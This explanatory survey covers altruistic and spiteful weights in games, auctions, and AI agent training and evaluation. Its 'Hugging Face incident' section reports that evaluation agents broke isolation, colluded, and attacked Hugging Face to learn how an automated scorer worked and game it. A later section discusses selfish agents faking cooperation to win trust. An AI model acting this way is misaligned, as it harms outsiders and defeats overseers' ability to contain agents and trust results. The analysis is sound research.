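Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, extended the proof to drivers with different weights. They also showed that the limit holds for learners that never settle on an equilibrium, as long as none of them would have done better on average by sticking to one route. Their altruism parameter is the same as w. The table gives the limits for delays that rise linearly with traffic. The "best equilibrium" column uses the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the best outcome.

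| Weight w | Many small drivers, worst equilibrium | A few large drivers, worst equilibrium | A few large drivers, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues explain both of the last two columns by noting that a caring driver has more reasons not to move, so more arrangements are stable, good and bad. The proofs don't show which of these arrangements drivers will reach, and the 2014 paper mentions no systematic real-world study of the question. In the example, selfish drivers leave the bad arrangement, but caring drivers never enter it if they start on their own roads.

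The effect of altruism also depends on the structure of the game. When each driver chooses one road and all roads are open to everyone, the worst pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) improves with altruism, from 1.33 at w = 0 to 1 at w = 1. In a class of games where firms decide where to build facilities and may duplicate one another's work, the limit is 2 at any weight from 0 to 1.

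Altruism can do the most damage when agents share the cost of a facility. Suppose ten agents split the cost of an old server, which is 20, so each pays 2. A new server would do the same job for 1 in total. A selfish agent would switch even if it had to pay for the new server alone, because it would save 1. An altruistic agent also considers the 2 that its departure would leave the other nine to cover, and at w = 0.5 that cancels out the saving. All ten can therefore stay with a server that costs twenty times as much as necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that n agents can end up paying at most n/(1 − w) times the minimum cost, a limit that grows without bound as w approaches 1.

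### Care that removes a deterrent

The drivers harmed each other by being considerate, even though nobody was trying to exploit them. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists also invite exploitation, partly because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal.

Suppose an attack earns the attacker 2 and costs the victim 4. If the victim retaliates, it recovers 0.5 and the attacker loses 3. A selfish victim will retaliate, so a selfish attacker expects to end up with −1 and does not attack. If the victim also gives weight w to the attacker's reward, retaliating changes the victim's total reward by 0.5 − 3w. This is negative when w is above 1/6, so the victim will not retaliate, and an attacker that knows this can attack safely.

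The attacker needs to know the victim's weight to predict whether the victim will retaliate. If it can't see the weight and thinks the victim will retaliate with probability p, it expects 2 − 3p from attacking. It is therefore deterred when p is above two thirds, even if this particular victim would not have retaliated.

Giving the attacker the same weight w as the victim doesn't always solve the problem. The attacker then weighs w times the victim's loss of 4 against its own gain of 2, so concern for the victim stops it only if w is above one half.

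| Weight of both agents | Would the victim retaliate? | Does the attack happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Yes | No |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Above 1/2 | No | No |

In the middle range, the agents care too much about each other to retaliate but not enough to refrain from attacking. Raising both weights from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore introduce attacks between agents that had been peaceful. The range depends on the payoffs. It would disappear if retaliation harmed the attacker less than it benefited the victim at those weights, but retaliation would then also deter the attacker less.

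Bernheim and Stark also argue that exploitability can leave everyone worse off, including the exploiter, because altruists act to protect themselves. Suppose the attack is possible only if the two agents first take part in a joint project that pays each of them 1. If the victim is selfish, there is no attack and both get 1. A victim with w = 0.5 expects its selfish partner to attack after the project, leaving the victim with −3 and the partner with 3. The victim's reward would be −3 + 0.5 × 3 = −1.5, so it refuses to take part and both get nothing. The selfish partner would gain from a believable promise not to attack, but it has no way to make one.

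### Bidding to make a rival pay

A spiteful agent will accept a loss to impose a loss on another agent. Spite is easy to study in auctions because a losing bidder can sometimes set the price the winner pays.

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, bidders submit hidden bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder's dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. Bidding more changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's value and its own bid, and then it wins at a loss.

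Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, gave bidders this reward:

if the agent wins: its value − the price

if the agent loses: w × (winner's value − the price), with w negative

In their example, two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If one bids its true value and the other has w = −1, the spiteful bidder does best to bid (v + 1)/2, where v is its own value. If it values the item at 0.4, it bids 0.7. When the rival's value is above 0.7, the rival wins but pays 0.7 instead of 0.4. When the rival's value is between 0.4 and 0.7, the spiteful bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to it. A spiteful bidder with a high value has less to gain from overbidding because it is less likely to lose, and one with a value of 1 bids exactly 1.

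If both bidders have w = −1, each bids (1 + 2v)/3 in equilibrium.

| | Both selfish | One spiteful, one bidding its value | Both spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder's profit | 0.167 | 0.125 (spiteful) | 0.056 |
| Second bidder's profit | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.556 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

A single spiteful bidder gives up 0.042 of its own profit to reduce its rival's by 0.125. Most of what the two bidders lose goes to the seller, and the rest is lost because the item sometimes goes to the bidder that values it less. When both bidders are equally spiteful, each one's profit falls by two thirds. The seller gains all of that lost profit, because the item again goes to the bidder that values it more.

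Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, used a slightly different formula:

reward = (1 − β) × own profit − β × rivals' profits

Here β = 0.5 corresponds to w = −1, and at β = 1 the bidder cares only about its rivals' losses. They also studied first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. Selfish bidders bid less than their value, because otherwise they would make no profit by winning. Spiteful bidders bid more, closer to their true value. In the two-bidder example, the bid rises from half the bidder's value at w = 0 to two thirds at w = −1.

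With selfish bidders, first-price and second-price auctions bring the seller the same average revenue. At w = −1, the second-price auction brings in 0.556 and the first-price auction 0.444. Brandt and colleagues proved that the second-price auction earns more whenever bidders have any interest in reducing others' profits but still care about their own. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) reports that Brandt and colleagues also showed that when spiteful bidders know each other's values, revenue falls in second-price auctions and rises in first-price ones.

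Positive weights have the reverse effect. Morgan and colleagues point out that Ettinger (2002) studied firms with a financial stake in each other's profits and got the same first-price bidding formula with the sign changed. At w = 0.5, two bidders would each offer a third of their value, and the seller's average revenue would drop from 0.333 to 0.222. As with collusion, bidders who care about each other gain at the seller's expense.

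A bidder may also act spitefully for commercial reasons. Morgan and colleagues mention concerns that firms in radio spectrum auctions could gain an advantage by making cash-strapped rivals overpay for licences. Such a bidder wants its rival to have less money because it expects to compete with that rival later. Someone who saw only the bids couldn't tell whether the bidder had this motive or simply enjoyed the rival's loss.

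Experiments with people fit the model fairly well. Morgan and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which people bid above the predicted level in both kinds of sealed-bid auction. Risk aversion could explain this in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones, where a selfish bidder's dominant strategy is to bid its value, whatever its attitude to risk. People overbid much less in open auctions with rising prices. Spite could partly explain this, because spiteful bidders have less reason to bid aggressively until only two remain. Another possible explanation is that people in sealed-bid auctions often overbid without being worse off, so they don't learn to stop. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* tested a version in which bidders knew each other's values. The results were broadly consistent with the model's prediction that the bidder with the lower value will bid too much and the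 one with the higher value will underbid in response.

Auction designers can try to remove the opportunity for spite. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) defines an auction as spite-free if honest bidding remains an equilibrium even when agents will harm others whenever doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff. The second-price auction is not spite-free, because a loser who knew the winning bid could raise its own bid to just below that amount, increasing the winner's payment without changing who wins. In the final round of a combinatorial clock auction, a format used in practice to sell several items together, a bidder can make a bid that guarantees it the items it has already secured, and can then raise what others pay without risk.

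### How training could produce spite

In these models, the weight is an assumption. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) examine how an AI system could acquire a negative weight that nobody intended in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group as well as a general wish to do harm. They suggest four ways training could produce spite.

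The most direct source of spite is selection on relative performance. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, two cooperators get 4 each, while an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A developer that keeps the agents with the highest scores will favour cooperation in such a pair, but one that keeps whichever agent beat its partner will favour defection, because a 3–0 win counts for more than a 4–4 draw. Harming the partner is then a reliable way to succeed, and an agent could learn to value it.

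Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, an agent with a weight below −0.25 prefers mutual defection to giving way. This preference works as a commitment to defect. A selfish partner that knows about it will give way, since it gets 1 by doing so and 0 by defecting. The spiteful agent then gets 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Two such agents would both defect and get 0, and the weight gives an agent no advantage if its partner can't detect it. Macé and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which games like Chicken can select for spite, but selection doesn't favour regard for others, positive or negative, if nobody can observe it.

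Training on human examples is another possible source. People often take revenge when it does them no good, and a system that learns to imitate them could learn the motive along with the behaviour. Finally, a useful tendency to punish could generalise badly. Suppose training produces agents that cooperate because each would retaliate forever against a defector. Nobody defects, so the agents never carry out the threat, and training doesn't correct it even if it is far too harsh.

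Developers could address these causes by selecting agents on their own scores instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefiting others, training on fewer zero-sum and Chicken-like games, filtering vengeful examples out of the data, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that they can penalise it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so an early influence might last even if the developer otherwise fails to control the system's goals. They aren't confident that this will work, because it requires developers to predict which motives training will produce and how those motives will carry over into the agent's eventual goals.

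Reducing spite also carries the risk that Bernheim and Stark described, that other agents may offer an AI system worse deals if they believe it is less willing to harm them. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know enough about the system's preferences to react to them, or may already have committed to a policy. The researchers still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, which makes spite hard to measure, because the same act can be meant to deter or simply to harm.

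Macé and colleagues support their case with theory and evidence about people, but ran no experiments on AI systems. The training results described earlier don't settle the question either. OpenAI Five had negative weights because its designers wrote them into the reward, and Baker's coalitions attacked outsiders without any negative weights. A more direct test would train some agents on rank and others on their own scores in the same game, then put both groups in a setting where harming others brings no advantage. Hughes and colleagues' button game, in which an agent could destroy its neighbour's apples but gain nothing by it, would be suitable if the two agents met only once. Deterrence could not then explain why an agent pressed the button.

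## Language-model agents that weigh others' payoffs

Nearly all the agents described so far started as untrained networks and learned about their partners from a single game. A language model already has habits from human writing and from its developer's training, so it may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma before anyone has trained it to play one. Because it also follows instructions, a weight on others' payoffs can come from a training reward or from a request in the prompt, and the two can conflict.

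### Training on the joint payoff

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran the training with five random seeds and compared several rewards:

- the model's own payoff
- the sum of both players' payoffs, which is a weight of 1
- a penalty for defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round
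- the model's own payoff combined with that penalty.

They call the sum utilitarian because it depends on an action's results, and the penalty deontological because it depends on the action itself. A model trained on the sum should keep cooperating with a partner that never does, just as a caring agent would. The penalty applies only after the partner has cooperated, so a model trained with it can retaliate against a defector without being penalized.

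The basic result from small networks also held for the language model, which learned to defect when the reward was its own payoff and to cooperate when the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Switching to a moral reward could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. The prompt always asked the model to get the highest score for itself, so a model trained to cooperate was following its training over the prompt. But it may have learned only which answer to give to this prompt, so its cooperation doesn't show that it came to value its partner's payoff. That would be an example of the gap between a training reward and a learned objective.

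Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models in four other matrix games, where some of the strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalises. This objection is serious because in the Stag Hunt and Chicken games used earlier, an agent with a weight of 1 should cooperate whatever its partner does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that had only learned to pick the cooperative action would do just as well as one that had learned to weigh its partner's payoff. Distinguishing the two requires a game in which the agents' combined payoff is highest when both choose the action that counted as defection in training.

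### Training on the model's own payoff

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's cooperative habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained pairs of open models on three games, with each model learning only from its own payoff. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name removed and the actions labelled A and B, so that a model couldn't just recall what it had read about the game. In the other two, the agents divided items they valued differently, and in one of these they could exchange messages first.

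To see why dividing items can be a dilemma, suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Each agent can ask for any number of hats and books. If they ask for more of an item than there is, the game divides it in proportion to their requests.

| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each asks only for the items it values more | 100 | 100 |
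| Alice asks for everything, Bob only for books | 105 | 50 |
| Both ask for everything | 55 | 55 |

Asking for everything raises an agent's payoff by 5 and lowers its partner's by 50, so restraint would be the dominant action for any agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight above 0.1. The models were trained without such a weight and became greedy in all three games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which did not receive this training and was set to reason only briefly, cooperated so readily that the greedy models could exploit it.

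Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, a method in which the weight on the partner's results changes during play. The weight is a positive constant times a running total of how much better or worse than average the agent's past actions turned out, with older actions counting for less. When the total is negative, the weight is too, and the agent learns to make its partner worse off. Models trained this way cooperated, punished greedy partners and held up against an opponent that kept learning how to beat them. Training requires both agents' payoffs, but the finished model plays without seeing its partner's.

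### Asking a model to be collective

Someone who uses a model through an app usually can't retrain it and has to rely on instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested such instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a group game with either a Collective or a Selfish attitude and then turn the description into a program. To avoid depending on one word, they used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, for a total of 9,216.

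The three games each lasted 20 rounds. The first was a public-goods game in which the pot doubles. In the second, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the third, agents share a resource that regrows if they hold back. At full stock, restraint gives each agent 2 per round, or 40 over the game. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, each gets 4 and the resource never regrows.

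An instruction to be "collective" doesn't specify how much weight to give others' payoffs, so the weight depends on the model. The researchers ran every program through all 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game to measure how much each model's Collective and Selfish strategies differed. Gemini's differed the least in all three games. For Claude and Gemini, the difference was much smaller in the shared-resource game than in the other two. Group welfare also varied substantially between models when each model's strategies played against one another.

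Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and attitude, and were more likely to copy those who earned more. In groups of 64, most users ended up with Selfish agents, and welfare was low. This is partly because free-riding in the public-goods game gains more in larger groups. A contributor in a group of four gets back half of what it puts in, so it would gain 0.5 per round by free-riding. In a group of 64, it gets back only 1/32, so it would gain about 0.97. Small groups also differ more by chance, so cooperators who are grouped together can earn enough for others to copy them. Reward exchange needed a binding contract to prevent this kind of drift, whereas a user can change a prompt at any time.

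Instructions can specify a numerical weight instead of a single adjective, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did in a prompt. The paper also trained GPT-4o on the choices that two kinds of agent would make in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One kind was purely selfish. The other, "homo moralis", gives some weight to what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. In the simultaneous game used earlier, homo moralis prefers to cooperate only if that weight is above one third. The same threshold applies to a weight on the partner's payoff, although a homo moralis need not care about its partner at all.

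### Free-riding without instructions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave its models no goal and no training on the game. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and a group whose members could not. In the table, a decision is classed as free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

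| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

The top four models are conventional, and the rest were trained to reason. The evidence that reasoning leads to free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Two of the three settings with heavy free-riding had only one run each, so the claim rests largely on o1-mini. At medium reasoning, o3-mini contributed an unremarkable 11 tokens and never free-rode. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, although the company's conventional models cooperated.

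The models were rarely aggressive. People in a similar experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama used 0.06 and even o3-mini at high reasoning used only 0.88. At that setting, o3-mini still earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that agents would get if nobody contributed, probably because of the punishments, each of which cost the sender 1 token and the target 3.

The researchers also varied the multiplier, which roughly tests whether the models were weighing others' payoffs. If all seven agents are in one group and we ignore fines and rewards, an agent gains by contributing when the weight it puts on each of the other agents' payoffs is above (7 − m)/(6m), where m is the multiplier.

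| Multiplier | Weight needed | Llama-3.3-70B contributed | o1-mini contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.81 | 94% | 20% |
| 1.6 | 0.56 | 94% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 94% | 7% |

An agent that puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs should contribute more readily as the multiplier rises. Llama contributed the same amount at every multiplier, and o1-mini contributed least at the highest one, where contributions helped the group most. o1-mini's drop may be due to chance, because its results varied widely and the highest and lowest multipliers had only one run each. Llama's behaviour fits a weight above 0.8, but it fits equally well with a habit of giving nearly everything.

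In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), by contrast, versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT all cooperated more in a public-goods game as the multiplier on contributions rose from 1.1 to 2.9. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a shared renewable resource.

### Newer models and fixed habits

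The largest of these comparisons, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), covered 25 models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, against about 37% for people in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or ability to reason, which suggests that the developer's training matters more than reasoning. The models that cooperated most did not demand less when bargaining, although they would be expected to if they gave others' payoffs a steady weight.

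*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model whose cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell within the human range, which it puts at 20% to 50%. Every model either cooperated far more than people do or didn't cooperate at all. In public-goods games, people usually start generous and give less as they see others free-ride. Only one of twelve models reproduced this decline. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced it well, with its contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%, so most of the models may have lacked reciprocity.

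Cooperating out of habit can leave everyone worse off. In a collective-risk game, players must jointly raise a target sum or risk losing whatever they have kept. Suppose each player has 40 and must contribute 20 to reach the target. When missing it carries a 90% risk of losing everything, players keep 4 on average if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone does. When the risk is only 10%, they keep 36 on average by contributing nothing, so even an agent that gives positive weight to others' payoffs has no reason to contribute.

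*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used this game to test GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in groups of six. It varied the risk, mixed two models in one group and placed single models among five partners that followed fixed rules. As the title indicates, the models' cooperation did not adapt to these conditions. According to the paper, groups should not be judged by how often they reach the target, since a group can succeed and still waste much of its money.

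### Wording and stakes

Changing only the description of a game can change how agents play it. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* presented its game as a community project, Llama's behaviour stayed the same, but free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%. The paper concludes that the models' core behaviour was unchanged. That is true of the ranking of the two models, but a drop of 23 points is large, and it comes from a single run with the new wording. The language of the prompt also matters. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that cooperation often collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English.

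*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticises studies that describe a model by its cooperation rate under one set of payoffs. It finds that the size of the stakes affects cooperation. A fixed weight on others' payoffs can't easily explain this, because scaling all payoffs equally doesn't change which action an agent with a fixed weight prefers. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model in a particular game, wording and language, and can't simply be converted into a value of w.

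### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a far larger group of language-model agents cooperated without being asked to during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing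 their own task to gather information for the "collective". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents seem to have valued one another's success and disregarded the outsider's losses, much like Baker's coalitions, but the incident was not a controlled test of shared reward. Nobody varied how much the agents' rewards depended on one another or ran a comparison group, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Self-interest could also explain much of the cooperation, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The apparent sacrifices are ambiguous too, because agents who recruited volunteers for risky experiments often chose those with little budget left, who had less to lose.

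## Inferring another agent's objective from what it does

Either self-interest or regard for peers could explain much of what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Any agent that has to predict a partner without seeing its reward faces the same ambiguity. Human drivers face it when they judge from another car's movements whether its driver will let them in.

### Estimating a driver's weight from motion

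*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for a self-driving car to make this judgement. It describes each driver by a social value orientation, the same angle that Madhushani and colleagues used as a training reward. The tangent of this angle is again the weight w, which is 0 for an egoistic driver (0°), 1 for a prosocial driver (45°) and −1 for a competitive driver (−45°). The car has to estimate a person's angle, whereas the designer chose the angle in the training experiments.

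Suppose the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An egoistic driver coming the other way will keep going, and a prosocial one may brake. The car works out which it is facing in four steps:

1. Beforehand, a program learns from recordings of human driving how much drivers care about things like delay, comfort and distance from other cars. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the payoffs that would explain it.
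2. For each possible angle, the car calculates how the other driver would move in a Nash equilibrium.
3. It compares these predictions with the driver's actual movements. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. It uses the most likely angle to predict what the driver will do next, and plans its own move accordingly.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted positions, relative to the simplest model.

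| Assumption about the other drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| They keep to their lanes and don't react | 1.000 |
| They react to one another, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each has one fixed angle, chosen to fit that merge best | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that the program keeps re-estimating | 0.753 |

The paper's headline 25% reduction in error is measured between the first row and the last. Part of that reduction comes from letting drivers react at all. Estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic model.

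The best model lets the angle change during a merge, so it is doubtful that the angle measures a lasting preference. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first, prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again after closing it. People's regard for strangers probably doesn't change that fast, and the driver may just have wanted to avoid a collision. Drivers who were merging also looked more competitive than those who were not (p < 0.002), but someone joining a congested motorway has more reason to push in, and the same person may make room for others a minute later. The estimate helps predict the next few seconds, even if it is weak evidence of what the driver values.

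The left turns were only simulated. Two egoistic cars drove on, then a third, altruistic car slowed down and the self-driving car turned in the gap. In a simulated merge, where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other. It then quickly settled near the true value and drifted away again after the merge, because a driver's actions give evidence of how much weight the driver gives to others only when they affect others.

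### Matching a partner's degree of cooperation

A car that has estimated another driver's angle must still decide how to treat that driver. The agents in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) estimate how cooperative a partner is and then cooperate about as much.

The experiments used a version of Gathering and a new game called Apple-Pear. In Apple-Pear, one agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, the other gets the reverse, and an agent loses 0.01 for each step. A cooperative agent picks up only the fruit it prefers, while a defecting agent takes either kind whenever the reward exceeds the penalty for the steps needed to reach it.

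Training a separate policy for every weight would take too long, so Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative and one defecting policy for each agent and mixed them. At a cooperation degree of 0.3, the probability of each action is 0.3 times its probability under the cooperative policy plus 0.7 times its probability under the defecting policy. If the cooperative policy would fire the beam 2% of the time in a given situation and the defecting policy 42%, the mixture fires it 30% of the time.

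Cooperation degrees can't be read as weights, because a degree of 0 corresponds to different weights in the two games. In Gathering, the two policies were trained with w = 0.5 and w = 0. In Apple-Pear, they came from joint training that counted the partner's payoff fully for one and a third as much for the other. Wang and colleagues also note that the degrees only rank policies, so an agent at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not twice as cooperative.

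The detector is a neural network that reads a sequence of game images. It learned from examples of the two original policies, labelled 1 and 0, but its output also rose almost linearly with the true degree when the partner played a mixture of them. It needed much shorter sequences in Apple-Pear (3 to 8 steps) than in Gathering (40 to 70).

During play, the agent smooths its estimates of its partner's degree of cooperation over time, adds a small bonus and adopts the result as its own degree. The bonus lets two defectors escape from mutual defection. If the bonus is 0.05 and both agents start at 0, each moves to 0.05, then sees the other at 0.05 and moves to 0.10, and both reach full cooperation after 20 updates. Against a partner that always defects, the agent stays at 0.05 and loses little.

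Pairs of these agents reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies. They took longer in Gathering, where the main evidence of defection is how often an agent fires, so both had to stop firing first. In Apple-Pear, an agent close to its favourite fruit picks it up whatever its policy, so agents often mistook defectors for cooperators. This mistake helped because it led the defectors' partners to cooperate.

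Wang and colleagues also tried opponents that switched between full cooperation and full defection. Their agent earned more than one that always cooperated, and the pair earned more in total than when the agent always defected. Detection was worse against opponents that switched quickly, because the agent needed several episodes to notice each change. All the opponents in these tests played mixtures of the policies the detector had learned from. An opponent that kept its rival from the apples in another way, such as by blocking its path without firing, might have passed as a cooperator.

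*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) proposes estimating the partner's weight directly. The agent starts with a probability for each weight between 0 and 1. When the partner acts, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance that a partner with that weight would have taken this action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It can then adopt the estimated weight itself, perhaps with a small bonus like Wang's. Baumann did not test the method, and says the chance of each action at each weight is very hard to estimate. An agent that misunderstands the game, or doesn't know how its partner understands it, can mistake cooperation for defection. If the game is symmetrical and both agents see everything, the agent can estimate these chances by working out what it would do itself at each weight.

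The agent could instead look at its own payoffs, which should be higher when its partner is cooperative. It would then not need to interpret individual actions, but it could mistake a run of bad luck for defection.

### Why the same behaviour fits many weights

Even an observer who understands the game perfectly learns little from one move about w, the weight an agent places on its partner's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agents play once, a cooperative move fits any weight above one third, and a defection fits any weight below it. Watching the agent play the same game with new partners doesn't narrow the range, but watching it play with different payoffs does, because an agent should give up c to give its partner b whenever w is above c/b.

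| Choice offered to the agent | Accepts if w is above | What it does | Weights that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 so that the partner gains 3 | 0.33 | Accepts | Above 0.33 |
| Pay 1 so that the partner gains 1.5 | 0.67 | Refuses | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Pay 1 so that the partner gains 2 | 0.50 | Accepts | 0.50 to 0.67 |

This works only if the choices have no later consequences. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma continues with probability 0.9 after each round, and the partner cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. As in Baker's repeated game, a selfish agent then does better to cooperate, because its expected total is 30 if it keeps cooperating and 13 if it defects now. So it behaves just like an agent with a weight of 0.5. With these payoffs, cooperating is better for a selfish agent at any continuation probability above one third.

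An observer who starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely will still think so after watching 100 rounds of cooperation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the chances that each type would make the observed move, and that ratio is 1 because both types are certain to cooperate in these rounds. If the agent then finds out that the next round is the last, it will defect if it is selfish and cooperate if its weight is 0.5, so the observer can identify its type from that one move. The 100 rounds were good evidence that the agent would keep cooperating while the game lasted, but no evidence about how it would behave at the end.

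Mistakes slow inference. Suppose the agents play one-off games, and each does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, the observer is 90% sure that an agent is caring after one cooperative move and about 99% sure after two. If agents make mistakes 40% of the time, one cooperative move makes the observer only 60% sure. The observer then reaches 99% only once the agent has cooperated 12 more times than it has defected, which takes about 60 games on average.

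An agent's beliefs and skill also affect what it does. In the stag game with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1 will hunt hare if it thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner will hunt stag. A selfish agent will hunt hare even if it puts that chance at 70%, because each estimate is below that agent's threshold for hunting stag. Someone who sees only the hare hunting can't tell whether the agent doesn't care about its partner or doesn't trust it enough. Skill can also make an agent look more or less caring than it is. Some caring agents in the pixel version of Stag Hunt learned to avoid the stag after bumping into it alone, and small networks in Gathering attacked less often than large ones although neither gave any weight to the rival.

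A selfish agent may also cooperate to be mistaken for a caring one, as in the models where doubt sustains cooperation. Suppose an observer runs a series of one-off trials before trusting an agent with something from which a selfish agent could take 10. Cooperating lowers a selfish agent's reward by 1 per trial, so it gains overall by passing nine trials but not eleven. An agent with a weight of 0.5 gains 0.5 each time it cooperates. The trials can separate the two only if they lower the selfish agent's reward by more than it could gain afterwards, and the observer has to know how much it could gain.

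### Judging others by one's own values

An agent that cares about others needs to know how well they are doing and whether they are likely to cooperate. Most of the training methods described so far gave it the other agents' payoffs. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents could see what the others observed and did during training, but not the payoffs they received.

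Each agent learned from experience to predict its own payoff, then used the same predictions for the other agents. For example, when another agent ate an apple, the observing agent estimated what it would have earned by eating the apple itself. Mohamed and colleagues put these estimates into the usual formulas, including a simple weight on others' payoffs, social value orientation, and guilt and envy. Morri and colleagues used a similar shortcut for two players.

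They tried this in two ways. In the first, the formula changed the agent's reward, and in the second, the reward stayed the same but the agent reinforced an action more strongly if the others' situations improved after it. They also gave many of the agents in the first group a look-ahead, which added the future payoff the agent would expect in the other's position. Without it, an agent that had just cleaned the river would look badly off even if apples were about to grow for it.

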